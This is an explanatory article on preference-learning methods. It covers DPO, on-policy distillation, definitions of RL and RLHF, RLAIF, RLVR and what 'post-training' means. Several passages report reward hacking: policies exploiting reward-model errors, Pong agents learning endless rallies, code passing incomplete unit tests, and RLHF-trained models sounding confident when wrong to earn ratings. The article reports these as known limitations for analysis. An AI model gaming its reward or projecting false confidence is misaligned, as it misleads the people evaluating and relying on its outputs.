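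L = −log σ(m), with m = β · [log(π(w | x)/π₀(w | x)) − log(π(l | x)/π₀(l | x))]

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m).

For example, suppose the reference model gives answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80%. Let β be 1, and suppose A's reward is 2 higher than B's. The best policy multiplies the odds of A against B by e², or about 7.4, so it gives A 65% of the time. For this policy m is 2, so the same model, used as a reward model, predicts that judges will prefer A 88% of the time.

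The update is

Δθ ∝ β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(w | x) − ∇log π(l | x)]

Unlike rejection sampling, DPO directly trains the model to make the rejected answer less likely. The factor σ(−m) is 0.5 at the start and 0.12 when m reaches 2, so training changes the model less on pairs it already ranks correctly and confidently.

### What "same optimum" assumes

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy, but it does not show that they produce the same model. It assumes that judges choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, that the network can represent the best policy, that training finds it, and that both methods use the same β and reference model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the derivation treats the reward model and the reference model as fixed.

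It also needs comparisons that cover every answer the model might give. Suppose nobody compared a third answer, C, with anything. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so a model that gives A 65% of the time, B 35% and C never has exactly the same loss as a model that gives A 6.5%, B 3.5% and C 90%. Yet the second model has become less likely to give the preferred answer than it was at the start of training.

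With RL on a reward model, a policy that gave C 90% of the time would sample it constantly. The reward model would score each sample, and the KL penalty would reduce its reward if C had been rare under the reference model. The score could be wrong, because the reward model wasn't trained on comparisons involving C either, and the policy might learn to exploit the mistake. A policy trained on fixed data therefore can't search for errors in a reward model or find and correct errors in its own behavior. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports results similar to or better than existing RLHF methods, including PPO, but leaves open how DPO generalizes to unfamiliar inputs compared with an explicit reward model.

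DPO counts as RL if we classify it by its objective or by the problem it solves, which is an offline contextual bandit with comparisons instead of scores. Whether its method counts as RL depends on which model generated the responses being compared. If they come from a fixed dataset generated by other models, the model being trained never tries anything itself. If developers keep sampling new pairs from the current model and asking judges to compare them, the model learns from judgments of its own attempts, even though the loss is the same.

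### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains a weaker model, the student, to behave like a stronger one, the teacher. In the ordinary version, the teacher writes answers and the student learns from them by SFT. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer, and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each token. A simple version of the update is

Δθ ∝ Σₜ aₜ · ∇log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), with aₜ = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

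If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the token's score is −2.3 and the update makes it less likely. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is +1.1.

This looks like a policy-gradient method with a separate score for each token. It also fits the RLHF objective. If β is 1 and the reward for an answer is log(π_T/π₀), where π_T is the teacher's probability for it, the formula for the best policy gives π_T.

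The feedback is closer to supervised learning, though, because the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token, including the ones the student didn't choose. It is like a driving instructor naming the right steering action wherever the learner ends up. Unlike in ordinary distillation, the student trains on its own mistakes, but if it matches the teacher perfectly, training no longer changes it, even where a different answer would be better.

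The two versions of distillation also measure distance in opposite directions. KL divergence isn't symmetric. Forward KL averages over what the reference model writes, and reverse KL averages over what the model in training writes:

forward: KL(reference ‖ model) = average over the reference's answers of log(reference/model)

reverse: KL(model ‖ reference) = average over the model's answers of log(model/reference)

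Suppose a reference model gives answers A and B 49.5% of the time each, and C 1% of the time.

| Model in training | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never gives B | 98.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 2.73 | 0.68 |
| Often gives C | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |

Forward KL is high when the model rarely produces text that the reference often produces, and reverse KL is high when the model often produces text that the reference rarely does. SFT on a teacher's answers minimizes forward KL from the teacher, so a student that can't fully match the teacher tends to spread its probability over everything the teacher might write. On-policy distillation uses reverse KL, as the RLHF penalty does, and mainly discourages text that is unlikely under the teacher.

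### Three traits instead of one label

In 2023, commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about whether repeated rejection sampling counts as RL. OpenAI had fine-tuned a model on outputs that human reviewers rated highly, a method it called FeedME. One commenter described this as a type of RL. Another thought this was an odd use of the term, because SFT doesn't assign credit over time and so doesn't train a model to aim for high-reward states.

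The first commenter replied that SFT on human demonstrations isn't RL. But if a model produces outputs, receives ratings, learns to imitate the best outputs and repeats the process, training does push it towards high reward. The second commenter ended up proposing to consider three traits separately:

- **Online data:** the model generates new training data as it learns.
- **Credit by state:** a reward makes the model more likely to reach the rewarding state in general, and not only by the path it took last time.
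- **A sharp optimum:** small differences in reward can eventually produce large differences in behavior, as the policy settles on the best option.

The second commenter still regarded anything with credit by state as definitely RL, and rated basic policy-gradient learning, or REINFORCE, as about "75% RL".

The third trait depends on details that a method's name doesn't specify. If a filter accepts every answer that scores at least 7 out of 10, training copies answers that score 7 as readily as those that score 10, so the model doesn't learn to prefer the better ones. Suppose instead that the chance of acceptance rises with quality, so that one answer passes 90% of the time and a worse one 60%. If both start out equally likely and the model fits the accepted answers perfectly in each round, the better answer is about 58 times as likely as the other after ten rounds.

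A KL penalty also keeps the optimal policy from putting all its probability on the highest-reward answer, so on a strict reading, the textbook form of RLHF would not count as reinforcement learning. In practice the penalty can be too weak for this to matter. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a reward gap of 1 between two answers multiplies the odds in favor of the better one by e⁵⁰ at the optimum, or about 5 × 10²¹.

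| Method | Who writes the data | Pushes bad outputs down directly? | Credit by state? | Sharp optimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | People or another model | No | No | No, it copies the mixture in the data |
| Repeated rejection sampling | The model, in rounds | No | No | Depends on the filter |
| DPO on fixed pairs | Usually earlier or other models | Yes | No | No, the reference model still matters |
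| On-policy distillation | The model | Yes | Scores each token but need not trace later effects | No, it copies the teacher |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | The model | Yes | No | Yes, for the reward it receives |
| Q-learning | The model or others | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second commenter illustrated credit by state with a small example. A learner has seen three paths, with high, medium and low rewards, which we can set at 10, 5 and 0:

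- s2 → s3, reward 10
- s1 → s4, reward 5
- s1 → s2 → s5, reward 0

The best path from s1 is s1 → s2 → s3, which the learner has never taken, but Q-learning can infer it. The value of going from s2 to s3 is 10, so the value of going from s1 to s2 is also 10 (or 9 with a discount factor of 0.9), which is more than the 5 for going to s4.

REINFORCE credits each choice with the result of the path that contained it. The only path that went from s1 to s2 earned 0, while the path from s1 to s4 earned 5, so the update favors s4. Filtered imitation with a pass mark of 5 discards the first of these paths and copies s1 → s4 and s2 → s3. Both methods need to explore further to find the best path, s1 → s2 → s3. If the policy still goes from s1 to s2 10% of the time, and from there to s3 90% of the time, it will take the best path about once in 11 attempts and can then learn from it. If it goes from s1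 to s2 only 0.1% of the time, this will take about 1,100 attempts.

The first commenter, who had doubted that Q-learning differed from REINFORCE in this way, accepted the example. The second commenter was unsure how much it showed about complex environments, since Q-learning succeeds in the example by looking one step ahead.

There is also reason to doubt the example when a language model writes a single answer. The state is the whole text so far, so two different paths never reach the same state, and Q-learning cannot join them as it did at s2. A value network can still help by giving similar texts similar values, but that depends on how well it generalizes. The example is more realistic for agents with tools, because two different series of commands can leave a computer's files in the same condition.

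### Does RL generalize better?

Experiments that compare SFT with RL usually change several traits at once. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, which reads both text and images, on two tasks and then tested it under changed rules. In the navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". In the card game, it had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

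| Test with changed rules | Starting model | After more RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, text only | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card game, text only | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, with images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |

The navigation figures are the share of individual steps the model got right, and the card figures are the share of games it solved. SFT and RL started from the same model and used the same amount of computation. RL also did better when the change was visual. For instance, training on black cards with RL raised the success rate on red ones from 23.6% to 41.2%, while training with SFT lowered it to 13.7%.

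The starting model had already been through SFT, so the comparison is between SFT followed by RL and SFT followed by more SFT. When Chu and colleagues applied RL to the base model in the card game, every run failed because the checker could not score the model's long, unstructured responses. RL also failed to repair a model that had been through too much SFT.

The RL runs also let the model read the checker's comments and revise its answer. In the text-only card game, RL improved performance under the changed rule by 5.99 points when the model had ten attempts, but by only 0.48 points when it had one. This suggests that much of the advantage in that game came from practice in correcting mistakes with the checker's help, which RL doesn't have to include.

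Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute SFT's poor generalization to its training data. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT on prompts that always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", a Qwen model solved none of the puzzles when the prompt gave the moves different names. But when the prompt used numbers for the moves and Lin and colleagues scored the answers by the old names, the model succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzles, but had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed in training.

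Their remedy was to use random words for the moves in each training example. They also tried training the model on written reasoning, known as chain of thought, rather than on answers alone. These are the Sokoban results for the Qwen model:

| Training | Original puzzles | Moves renamed as letters | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, fixed prompts, answers only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
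| SFT, varied prompts, answers only | 91% | 92% | 89% | 9% |
| SFT, fixed prompts, reasoning | 100% | 73% | 80% | 28% |
| SFT, varied prompts, reasoning | 100% | 97% | 98% | 40% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 76% | 69% | 10% |

Varied prompts fixed the problem with new names but not with harder puzzles, where the reasoning helped. With both varied prompts and reasoning, SFT beat RL on all but one test across the two games. The exception was the card game with five cards instead of four, where a Llama model solved 37% after RL and 23% after SFT.

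These results show that SFT can generalize well, but the SFT data still depended on RL. Lin and colleagues trained another model with RL on each game and used only its correct responses as the reasoning examples. The RL baseline was also weak in places, with the Llama model solving only 43% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL. The Sokoban reward was for matching an expert's move, so this was RL on a labelled dataset. Lin and colleagues also didn't repeat the navigation test that produced the fall from 80.8% to 1.3%.

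The debate has since moved towards the content of the training data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL generalizes better but proposes closing the gap by filtering the SFT data. If better data can close the gap, knowing that a developer used SFT is little help in predicting how the model will generalize unless one also knows how varied the prompts were and where the answers came from.

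### Why RL forgets less

Fine-tuning on a new task can damage abilities a model already had. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They ran dozens of SFT and RL configurations and compared models that did equally well on the new task. The RL models kept much more of their performance on unrelated tests than the SFT models, even though they were trained without a KL penalty.

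To find out why, the researchers used a small network that labels images of handwritten digits, where any even digit is a correct label for an even image and any odd digit for an odd one. They measured forgetting on images of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify. A curve based on forward KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), whichever training method they used. In the language models, the figure was 71%. Changes in the network's parameters predicted forgetting much less well.

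RL tends to produce a smaller shift because it starts from what the model already does. Suppose the original network, shown a 4, answers "4" 60% of the time, "8" 20% and an odd digit 20%. RL that rewards any even digit can make the network always correct by moving it to "4" 75% of the time and "8" 25%, for a reverse KL of 0.22. SFT on labels that always say "8" also makes it always correct, but the reverse KL is 1.61. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the correct policy with the lowest reverse KL.

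That theorem doesn't fully explain the measurements, because forgetting tracked forward KL most closely. If the original policy is sometimes wrong, a policy that is never wrong has infinite forward KL from it, because it gives zero probability to the original's wrong answers. However, reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93 in the digit experiment.

Unlike SFT, RL trains the model on its own answers and makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues used four methods to separate these two differences on the science questions.

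| | Learns only from good answers | Also learns from bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's own answers** | Policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| **Answers collected in advance** | SFT | SimPO, a relative of DPO |

The two methods in the top row forgot less and moved a shorter distance in KL, while SimPO behaved like SFT. So the difference on this task comes from on-policy data rather than negative examples. Lai and colleagues also reported in the same year that RL forgets less than SFT, but they attributed this to negative examples. The four-way test is direct evidence against their explanation, although it covers only one task and one way of using offline negative examples.

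Even on-policy data seem to matter mainly because of the model that training on them produces. In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which always-correct labels were closest to the original network's answers. SFT on those labels forgot less than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model also matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. A developer can therefore get RL's advantage with SFT by choosing the right data. For most language tasks nobody can calculate the ideal data, but sampling from the model is a practical way to get close.

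Staying close to the original model may not explain generalization as well as it explains forgetting. When Lin and colleagues added penalties to SFT to keep the model near its starting point, the model performed better with renamed moves and cards. But varied prompts helped more, and the penalties sometimes slightly reduced performance on harder puzzles.

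## What RLHF includes and excludes

DPO and rejection sampling can both train a model on human preferences, so whether they count as RLHF depends partly on whether they count as RL. It also depends on what "from human feedback" means. A person can compare two answers, write principles for an AI judge, or write the tests that a program runs, and in each case human judgment enters the reward at a different point. Researchers have defined RLHF in several ways, partly because the methods are older than the name.

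### Learning from approval before 2017

In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) trained an agent on scores that a person gave while watching it act. The agent uses supervised learning to predict those scores, then takes the action with the highest predicted score. It doesn't add up scores over future steps, because a trainer who approves of an action has presumably already considered its consequences. By its third game of Tetris, the agent cleared more than 50 lines on average, and it learned about ten times faster than the best agents without a human trainer.

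*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) found that the scores people give an agent depend on how well it currently behaves, which is a problem for methods that treat those scores as a fixed reward. For example, a trainer might praise a robot for a slow approach to a ball on the first day and criticize the same approach a week later. A model that averages the two scores would rate the approach at about zero. The paper's algorithm, COACH, instead treats each score as an estimate of the action's advantage over what the agent usually does. The researchers used COACH to teach several behaviors to a small wheeled robot.

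Comparisons reduce this problem because the judge sees both options at once. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) and *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) independently introduced what became known as preference-based RL. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) argued that real problems often have no numerical rewards, or that designers choose them arbitrarily to suit the algorithm. Doctors might struggle to say how many points to subtract for a patient's death, but they can easily say that recovery is better.

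### The 2017 experiment

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this idea up to deep neural networks, video games and simulated robots. Their system ran three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and an RL algorithm updates its policy to maximize predicted reward.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equal or impossible to compare.
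3. A reward model learns from all the comparisons so far to predict a reward for each step.

Christiano and colleagues added up the predicted rewards over each clip and used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference between the two totals into the probability that a person prefers one clip to the other. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never exceeds 95%, however large the difference. They trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

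Most of the tasks already had a standard score, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure how well it had learned. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to compare two clips and spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours on each task, judging less than 1% of the agent's behavior. Some runs replaced the contractors with a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher score.

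| Task | Comparisons | Result, against RL on the true score |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 | Nearly as good on all eight |
| The same tasks | 1,400, simulated judge | Slightly better |
| Pong and BeamRider | 3,300, simulated judge | Equal or close |
| Space Invaders and Breakout | Simulated judge | Large improvement, but never equal |
| Q*bert | 5,500, people | Failed to beat the first level |
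| Enduro, a racing game | 5,500, people | Better |

Human judgments worked better than the true score in Enduro because an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so the score gave it little to learn from. The contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q*bert, human judgments were less useful because short clips of the game can be confusing and hard to judge.

The method also worked for behavior that had no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

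When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent learns. Ouyang and colleagues followed this advice only in part when they trained InstructGPT. They note that developers can keep repeating the comparison and RL steps, but most of their comparisons were of answers from the SFT models, with some from models already trained with PPO.

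The 2017 agents were trained without text pretraining or demonstrations. InstructGPT added both but kept the central loop of comparisons, reward model and RL.

### How the name spread

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the term "RLHF" to a 2021 paper from Anthropic, the InstructGPT paper and OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT. The Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), spells out "reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)" and cites the 2017 experiment as the source of the method. Kaufmann and colleagues say that the 2017 paper used the older name, preference-based RL, though its text mostly refers to "human preferences" and "human feedback".

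RLHF and the older term "preference-based RL" originally meant the same thing. Later, many researchers came to associate RLHF with reward models and deep neural networks, and preference-based RL with training a policy directly on preferences. By that convention, DPO would be preference-based RL and not RLHF. But other researchers include methods with reward models in preference-based RL, so the meaning of that term varies too.

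### Four definitions

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives the narrowest of the common definitions. It uses "RLHF" for methods that combine "feedback collection, reward modeling, and policy optimization". These correspond to the second and third steps of the InstructGPT recipe, except that the definition allows any RL algorithm. Some people use the term even more narrowly, for PPO against a reward model, but this would exclude the 2017 experiment, which used two other policy-gradient algorithms.

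Kaufmann and colleagues define RLHF as any approach in which human feedback defines the objective of an RL agent. They compare it with preference-based RL and with semi-supervised RL, in which an agent receives a reward for only some of its experiences. The table summarizes their classification.

| What people provide | Preference-based RL | Semi-supervised RL | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons or rankings of behavior, states or actions | Yes | No | Yes |
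| Approval or a score for a single behavior | No | Yes | Yes |
| Corrections, advice, comments in words, or implicit signals | No | No | Yes |

The first row contains relative judgments and the second contains absolute ones. RLHF covers both, as well as feedback that is not a rating, such as a person correcting a robot's movement.

Having defined RLHF this broadly, Kaufmann and colleagues survey only work that meets four criteria:

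- The system learns a reward model and uses it to train the policy.
- Human feedback is the only source of information about the objective.
- People give feedback interactively, while the system learns.
- The system can keep learning without waiting for feedback, so nobody has to be there all the time.

COACH fits the survey's definition but fails the first and last criteria, because it has no reward model and learns only while a trainer is giving feedback. InstructGPT clearly meets those two. It meets the third only partly, since most of the comparisons were collected before RL began. On a strict reading it also fails the second, because its objective included a KL penalty and a pretraining term that no labeler had asked for. The criteria limit what the survey covers, so a method can fail one and still be RLHF.

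A third definition comes from the 2023 LessWrong discussion about FeedME, OpenAI's method of fine-tuning on highly rated outputs. One commenter complained that "RLHF" was becoming confusing because some people used it for PPO against a reward model and others for any RL technique whose reward comes from human reviewers. The broader use includes FeedME if fine-tuning on selected outputs counts as RL, as this commenter thought.

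Lambert places RLHF within preference fine-tuning, a category that also includes DPO and related methods. He adds that in everyday use, "RLHF" has come to refer to several overlapping approaches, and that in early 2023 it covered much of what people now call post-training. The meaning shifts even within his own textbook, which presents DPO as an alternative to RLHF in one passage and lists models trained with DPO among those that show the benefits of RLHF in another.

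RLHF can also be defined broadly as any training of a model's behavior on human judgments of its outputs, whether or not the algorithm is RL.

### When an AI model or a program gives the reward

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) has a language model do the judging. The term comes from a 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic uses for its Claude models. Lambert describes two stages of the method. In the first, a model answers a prompt, criticizes its answer using a written principle, such as whether the answer encourages violence, and revises it. After several rounds, developers fine-tune the model on the final answers, which is a form of SFT.

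The second stage produces the reward. A language model reads a prompt, two answers labeled A and B, and one or more principles, and chooses the answer that fits the principles better. With early models, developers could determine the choice by comparing the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" as the next token. In the 2022 paper, the AI model judged only harmlessness, while people still compared answers for helpfulness. Both sets of comparisons trained a reward model, and RL then proceeded as it did for InstructGPT.

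People choose the principles and write the AI judge's instructions, and Casper and colleagues point out that the judge was trained on text that people wrote. But nobody has to look at the two answers the judge compares. If it wrongly labels a scene in a crime novel as encouraging violence, the error goes into the reward model unless someone happens to check.

Casper and colleagues report that people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time in three studies. For comparison, the InstructGPT labelers disagreed with one another about 27% of the time. The tasks were different, but the figures suggest that an AI judge can sometimes agree with a person about as often as a second person would.

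The kind of error matters as well as the number. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments have high noise and low bias, and AI judgments the reverse. If 11 people each judge correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 92% of the time. Asking an AI judge the same question 11 times doesn't help if it makes the same mistake every time. Human mistakes aren't always independent either. Casper and colleagues note that annotators looking for text that satisfies certain constraints can share a preference for evasive answers.

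Rubric-based RL breaks the judgment into a checklist for each prompt. Lambert's example is a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. The rubric requires exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and includes a criterion for clear and engaging writing. A language model usually writes the rubric, and a language model then grades each answer against it.

Lambert also reproduces instructions for writing rubrics for science questions. Under these instructions, a rubric has 7 to 20 items, with weights of 1 to 5 for desirable features and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. Suppose a shorter rubric has three desirable features with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and one mistake with a weight of −1. If the developer adds up the weights, an answer that has the first two features and makes the mistake gets a reward of 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. Here people influence the reward mainly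 through the instructions and, for some tasks, through a reference answer that the rubric writer can consult.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores a model's outputs with a program instead of a judge. Real Python's glossary entry *reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)* gives the example of unit tests, which are short checks that a piece of code produces the right results. For a mathematics problem, the program can compare the final answer with a reference answer. Lambert and his colleagues coined the term RLVR in the fall of 2024 for their work on Tülu 3, an open language model.

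People exercise judgment in RLVR before the model writes anything, when they choose the problems and decide what counts as correct. If a programmer asks for a function that returns the absolute value of a number but tests it only on positive numbers, a function that returns its input unchanged passes every test and earns full reward. A confident tone doesn't help a function pass a unit test, but it can sway human approval. Casper and colleagues note that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, which can earn them better ratings.

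### Testing the definitions

The table applies the definitions to seven training procedures. The row for RLAIF assumes that an AI model makes all the comparisons.

| Procedure | Casper and colleagues | Any RL with rewards from human reviewers | Kaufmann and colleagues | Preference fine-tuning (Lambert) | Any training on human judgments of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's RL stage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
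| Llama 2's rejection sampling | Unclear | Yes, if it counts as RL | Yes, if it counts as RL | Yes | Yes |
| DPO on human comparisons | No | Only if it counts as RL | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | No | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| RL with AI-graded rubrics | No | No | Doubtful | No | No |
| RLVR | No | No | No | No | No |
| SFT on human demonstrations | No | No | No | No | No |

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat, a chatbot it released in 2023, with both PPO and rejection sampling, using reward models trained on human preferences. Casper and colleagues give it as an example of RLHF, but because Meta also used PPO, the example doesn't show whether rejection sampling would qualify on its own. Their description of the last step of RLHF requires RL. Elsewhere they suggest that a sampling strategy such as rejection sampling could replace the RL algorithm, but they don't say whether the result would still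 be RLHF. Lambert, however, calls rejection sampling "the most basic RLHF technique".

Casper et al. and Kaufmann et al. disagree on whether DPO counts as RLHF. Casper et al. list it among supervised methods that complement or replace RL, though they note its similarity to offline RL. Kaufmann et al. describe optimizing a policy directly on human feedback as "RLHF without reward learning". Both positions are consistent with how DPO works, since it trains on human preferences without a separate reward model or an RL loop.

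A developer can also run DPO on comparisons made by an AI model. This is still preference fine-tuning, but no human judges the outputs and, if the comparisons come from a fixed dataset, the model does not learn by trial and error. Calling it RLHF would misleadingly suggest that it uses both reinforcement learning and human feedback.

The two "doubtful" entries depend on whether a written principle counts as feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues accept comments in natural language, but a constitution is a general instruction that people write in advance, not a response to something the model did. They also describe RLHF as letting people refine the objective during training. A developer who reads the model's answers and keeps rewriting the principles would fit that description better than one who writes them once.

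SFT on human demonstrations doesn't count as RLHF under any of the definitions, even though people contribute more to it than to any other procedure in the table. They write the answers themselves, so they never evaluate the model's attempts. Ouyang and colleagues make the same distinction, using "RLHF" for the training that follows SFT. But they also mention earlier InstructGPT models that learned only from demonstrations, so you can't tell from a model's name whether its developers used RLHF.

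### Is RLHF "barely RL"?

In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that RLHF is "just barely RL". According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he compared it with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that surpassed the best human Go players. AlphaGo played against itself and was rewarded for winning. To train it with RLHF instead, developers would show people pairs of board positions and ask which they liked better. After collecting about 100,000 comparisons, they would train a reward model to imitate this "vibe check", then use RL to train the program to reach positions that the reward model scored highly.

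Karpathy gave two reasons, quoted by Willison (2024), for expecting this to work much less well. First, the reward model predicts what looks good to people, which is only a proxy for solving the problem. Second, if training goes on too long, the policy learns to get high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Karpathy also explained that developers use RLHF anyway because nobody has an objective reward for a task such as summarizing an article.

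These are good reasons to distrust the reward, but they don't show that the learning isn't RL. Sutton and Barto's account of RL doesn't require the reward to match what the designer wants. Their maze robot, which gets a point for escaping no matter how long it takes, is still an RL agent even though its reward is badly chosen. A language model trained with PPO also tries out answers and learns from their scores, whether those scores come from a reward model or a unit test.

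The 2017 experiment gives mixed evidence on whether a reward based on approval has to perform worse. In Enduro, human judgments trained a better driver than the game's own score did. But anyone can see whether one car is catching up with another, while a Go player may not recognize a good move by a much stronger program. Karpathy probably had in mind something closer to Q*bert, where people found the clips hard to judge.

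Exploiting the reward model is most dangerous when the reward model stays fixed. Casper and colleagues say that developers usually deal with this by collecting new comparisons after a certain amount of training. Doing so too often wastes labels, but waiting too long lets the policy reach outputs for which the reward model is unreliable. New comparisons can correct the reward model's mistakes, but not mistakes made by the people comparing the outputs.

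Karpathy also wrote that nobody had yet convincingly shown "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain at scale. Developers have since used RLVR to train many reasoning models, mostly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Those are not open domains in Karpathy's sense. Rubrics are meant to extend RL to tasks without a single correct answer, but they again require a judge whose assessment may be wrong. The Decoder later reported that Karpathy had become pessimistic about RL for training language models in general and saw more promise in interactive environments where a model can test its decisions.

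### What each definition is good for

Casper and colleagues' definition is best for claims about reward models. A policy can learn to exploit errors in a reward model only if training optimizes against one, so evidence of such errors in InstructGPT doesn't automatically apply to a model trained with DPO on fixed preference pairs. The definition also affects which problems they call fundamental, meaning those that developers can't fully solve without a method that is "no longer a form of RLHF". If RLHF included AI judges, for instance, improving the judges could count as improving RLHF rather than replacing it.

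A definition that requires RL but allows any algorithm is useful for questions about trial and error. With repeated rejection sampling or PPO, a model can discover a new way to please its reviewers, but with DPO on a fixed dataset it can't. Kaufmann and colleagues' definition is more helpful for deciding how to ask people what they want, because it puts correcting a robot arm and comparing two chatbot answers in the same framework.

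Lambert's term "preference fine-tuning" is safer than "RLHF" for describing how a developer built a model, because it doesn't imply a particular algorithm or a human judge. With this term, a careful writer also has to say whether people or an AI model made the comparisons.

The broadest sense of RLHF, any training on human judgments of outputs, is the right one for questions about the evaluators. Casper and colleagues note that about half of the evaluators in OpenAI's reported figures were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and about half were aged 25 to 34. If evaluators share a bias, a model can learn it whether it is trained with PPO, DPO or rejection sampling.

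## What post-training includes and excludes

As developers added stages to the InstructGPT recipe, RLHF became only one part of the process, and they needed a name for the whole. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) dates the shift from "RLHF" to "post-training" to 2024. The newer term has at least three definitions, which classify the training of a 2022 chatbot in the same way but differ on several things that developers now do routinely.

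### Time, purpose and method

Lambert's textbook gives three definitions of post-training. The first is based on timing and covers all training after the large-scale next-token training on web text. The second is based on purpose and covers the techniques that make a language model more useful for later tasks. The third is based on method and describes a multi-stage process that uses SFT, preference fine-tuning and RLVR.

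The definition by purpose is hard to apply, because developers work on usefulness and safety from the start. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports alignment improvements in both the pretraining data and the grading of answers during RL. If post-training meant any work that makes a model safer, it would include choosing web pages for pretraining.

A list of methods goes out of date. Lambert's three leave out on-policy distillation, which the same textbook describes as the last stage of several 2026 recipes. The list also can't separate SFT from pretraining by the loss, because both use the same one and differ only in data and settings. For example, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, used batches of 1,024 rows of 4,096 tokens in pretraining, or about 4.2 million tokens per update, and batches of 256 prompts in post-training.

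The definition by time is the most practical of the three. It covers new methods and requires no guesses about a developer's aims, but someone has to decide when pretraining ended.

Researchers have also used "post-training" in two older senses. One is in "post-training quantization", which means storing a finished model's parameters with fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. For example, 7 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Quantization happens after training and makes the model more useful, but it needn't involve further training.

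The other sense comes from work on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. *BERT Post-Training for Review Reading Comprehension and Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis* (2019) used the word to mean extra training on customer reviews, done after general pretraining and before fine-tuning on the final task. Most researchers would now call this continued pretraining or mid-training.

### Where pretraining ends

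Mid-training usually means training on a smaller, better selection of text near the end of pretraining, often while the developer gradually lowers the learning rate. It uses next-token prediction, like the rest of pretraining, but developers choose the data to build particular skills. Lambert counts it as post-training in a passage that includes everything "close to and after the end of pretraining". A later definition in the same chapter, based on when training happens, seems to exclude it.

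*Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists pretraining as one of the stages where researchers use RL, alongside alignment and reasoning. The paper also sometimes uses "post-training" to mean only the reasoning stage, which comes after alignment. Under that definition, classic RLHF would come before post-training.

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) is a hard case for all three definitions. It has a model reason before predicting the next token of ordinary text, then rewards the model if the prediction matches the actual next token. The reward is verifiable, so by method this is RLVR. Its purpose is closer to pretraining, since the model learns to predict text in general. But the experiments started from a model that had already been through pretraining and post-training, so by timing it was post-training, despite the name.

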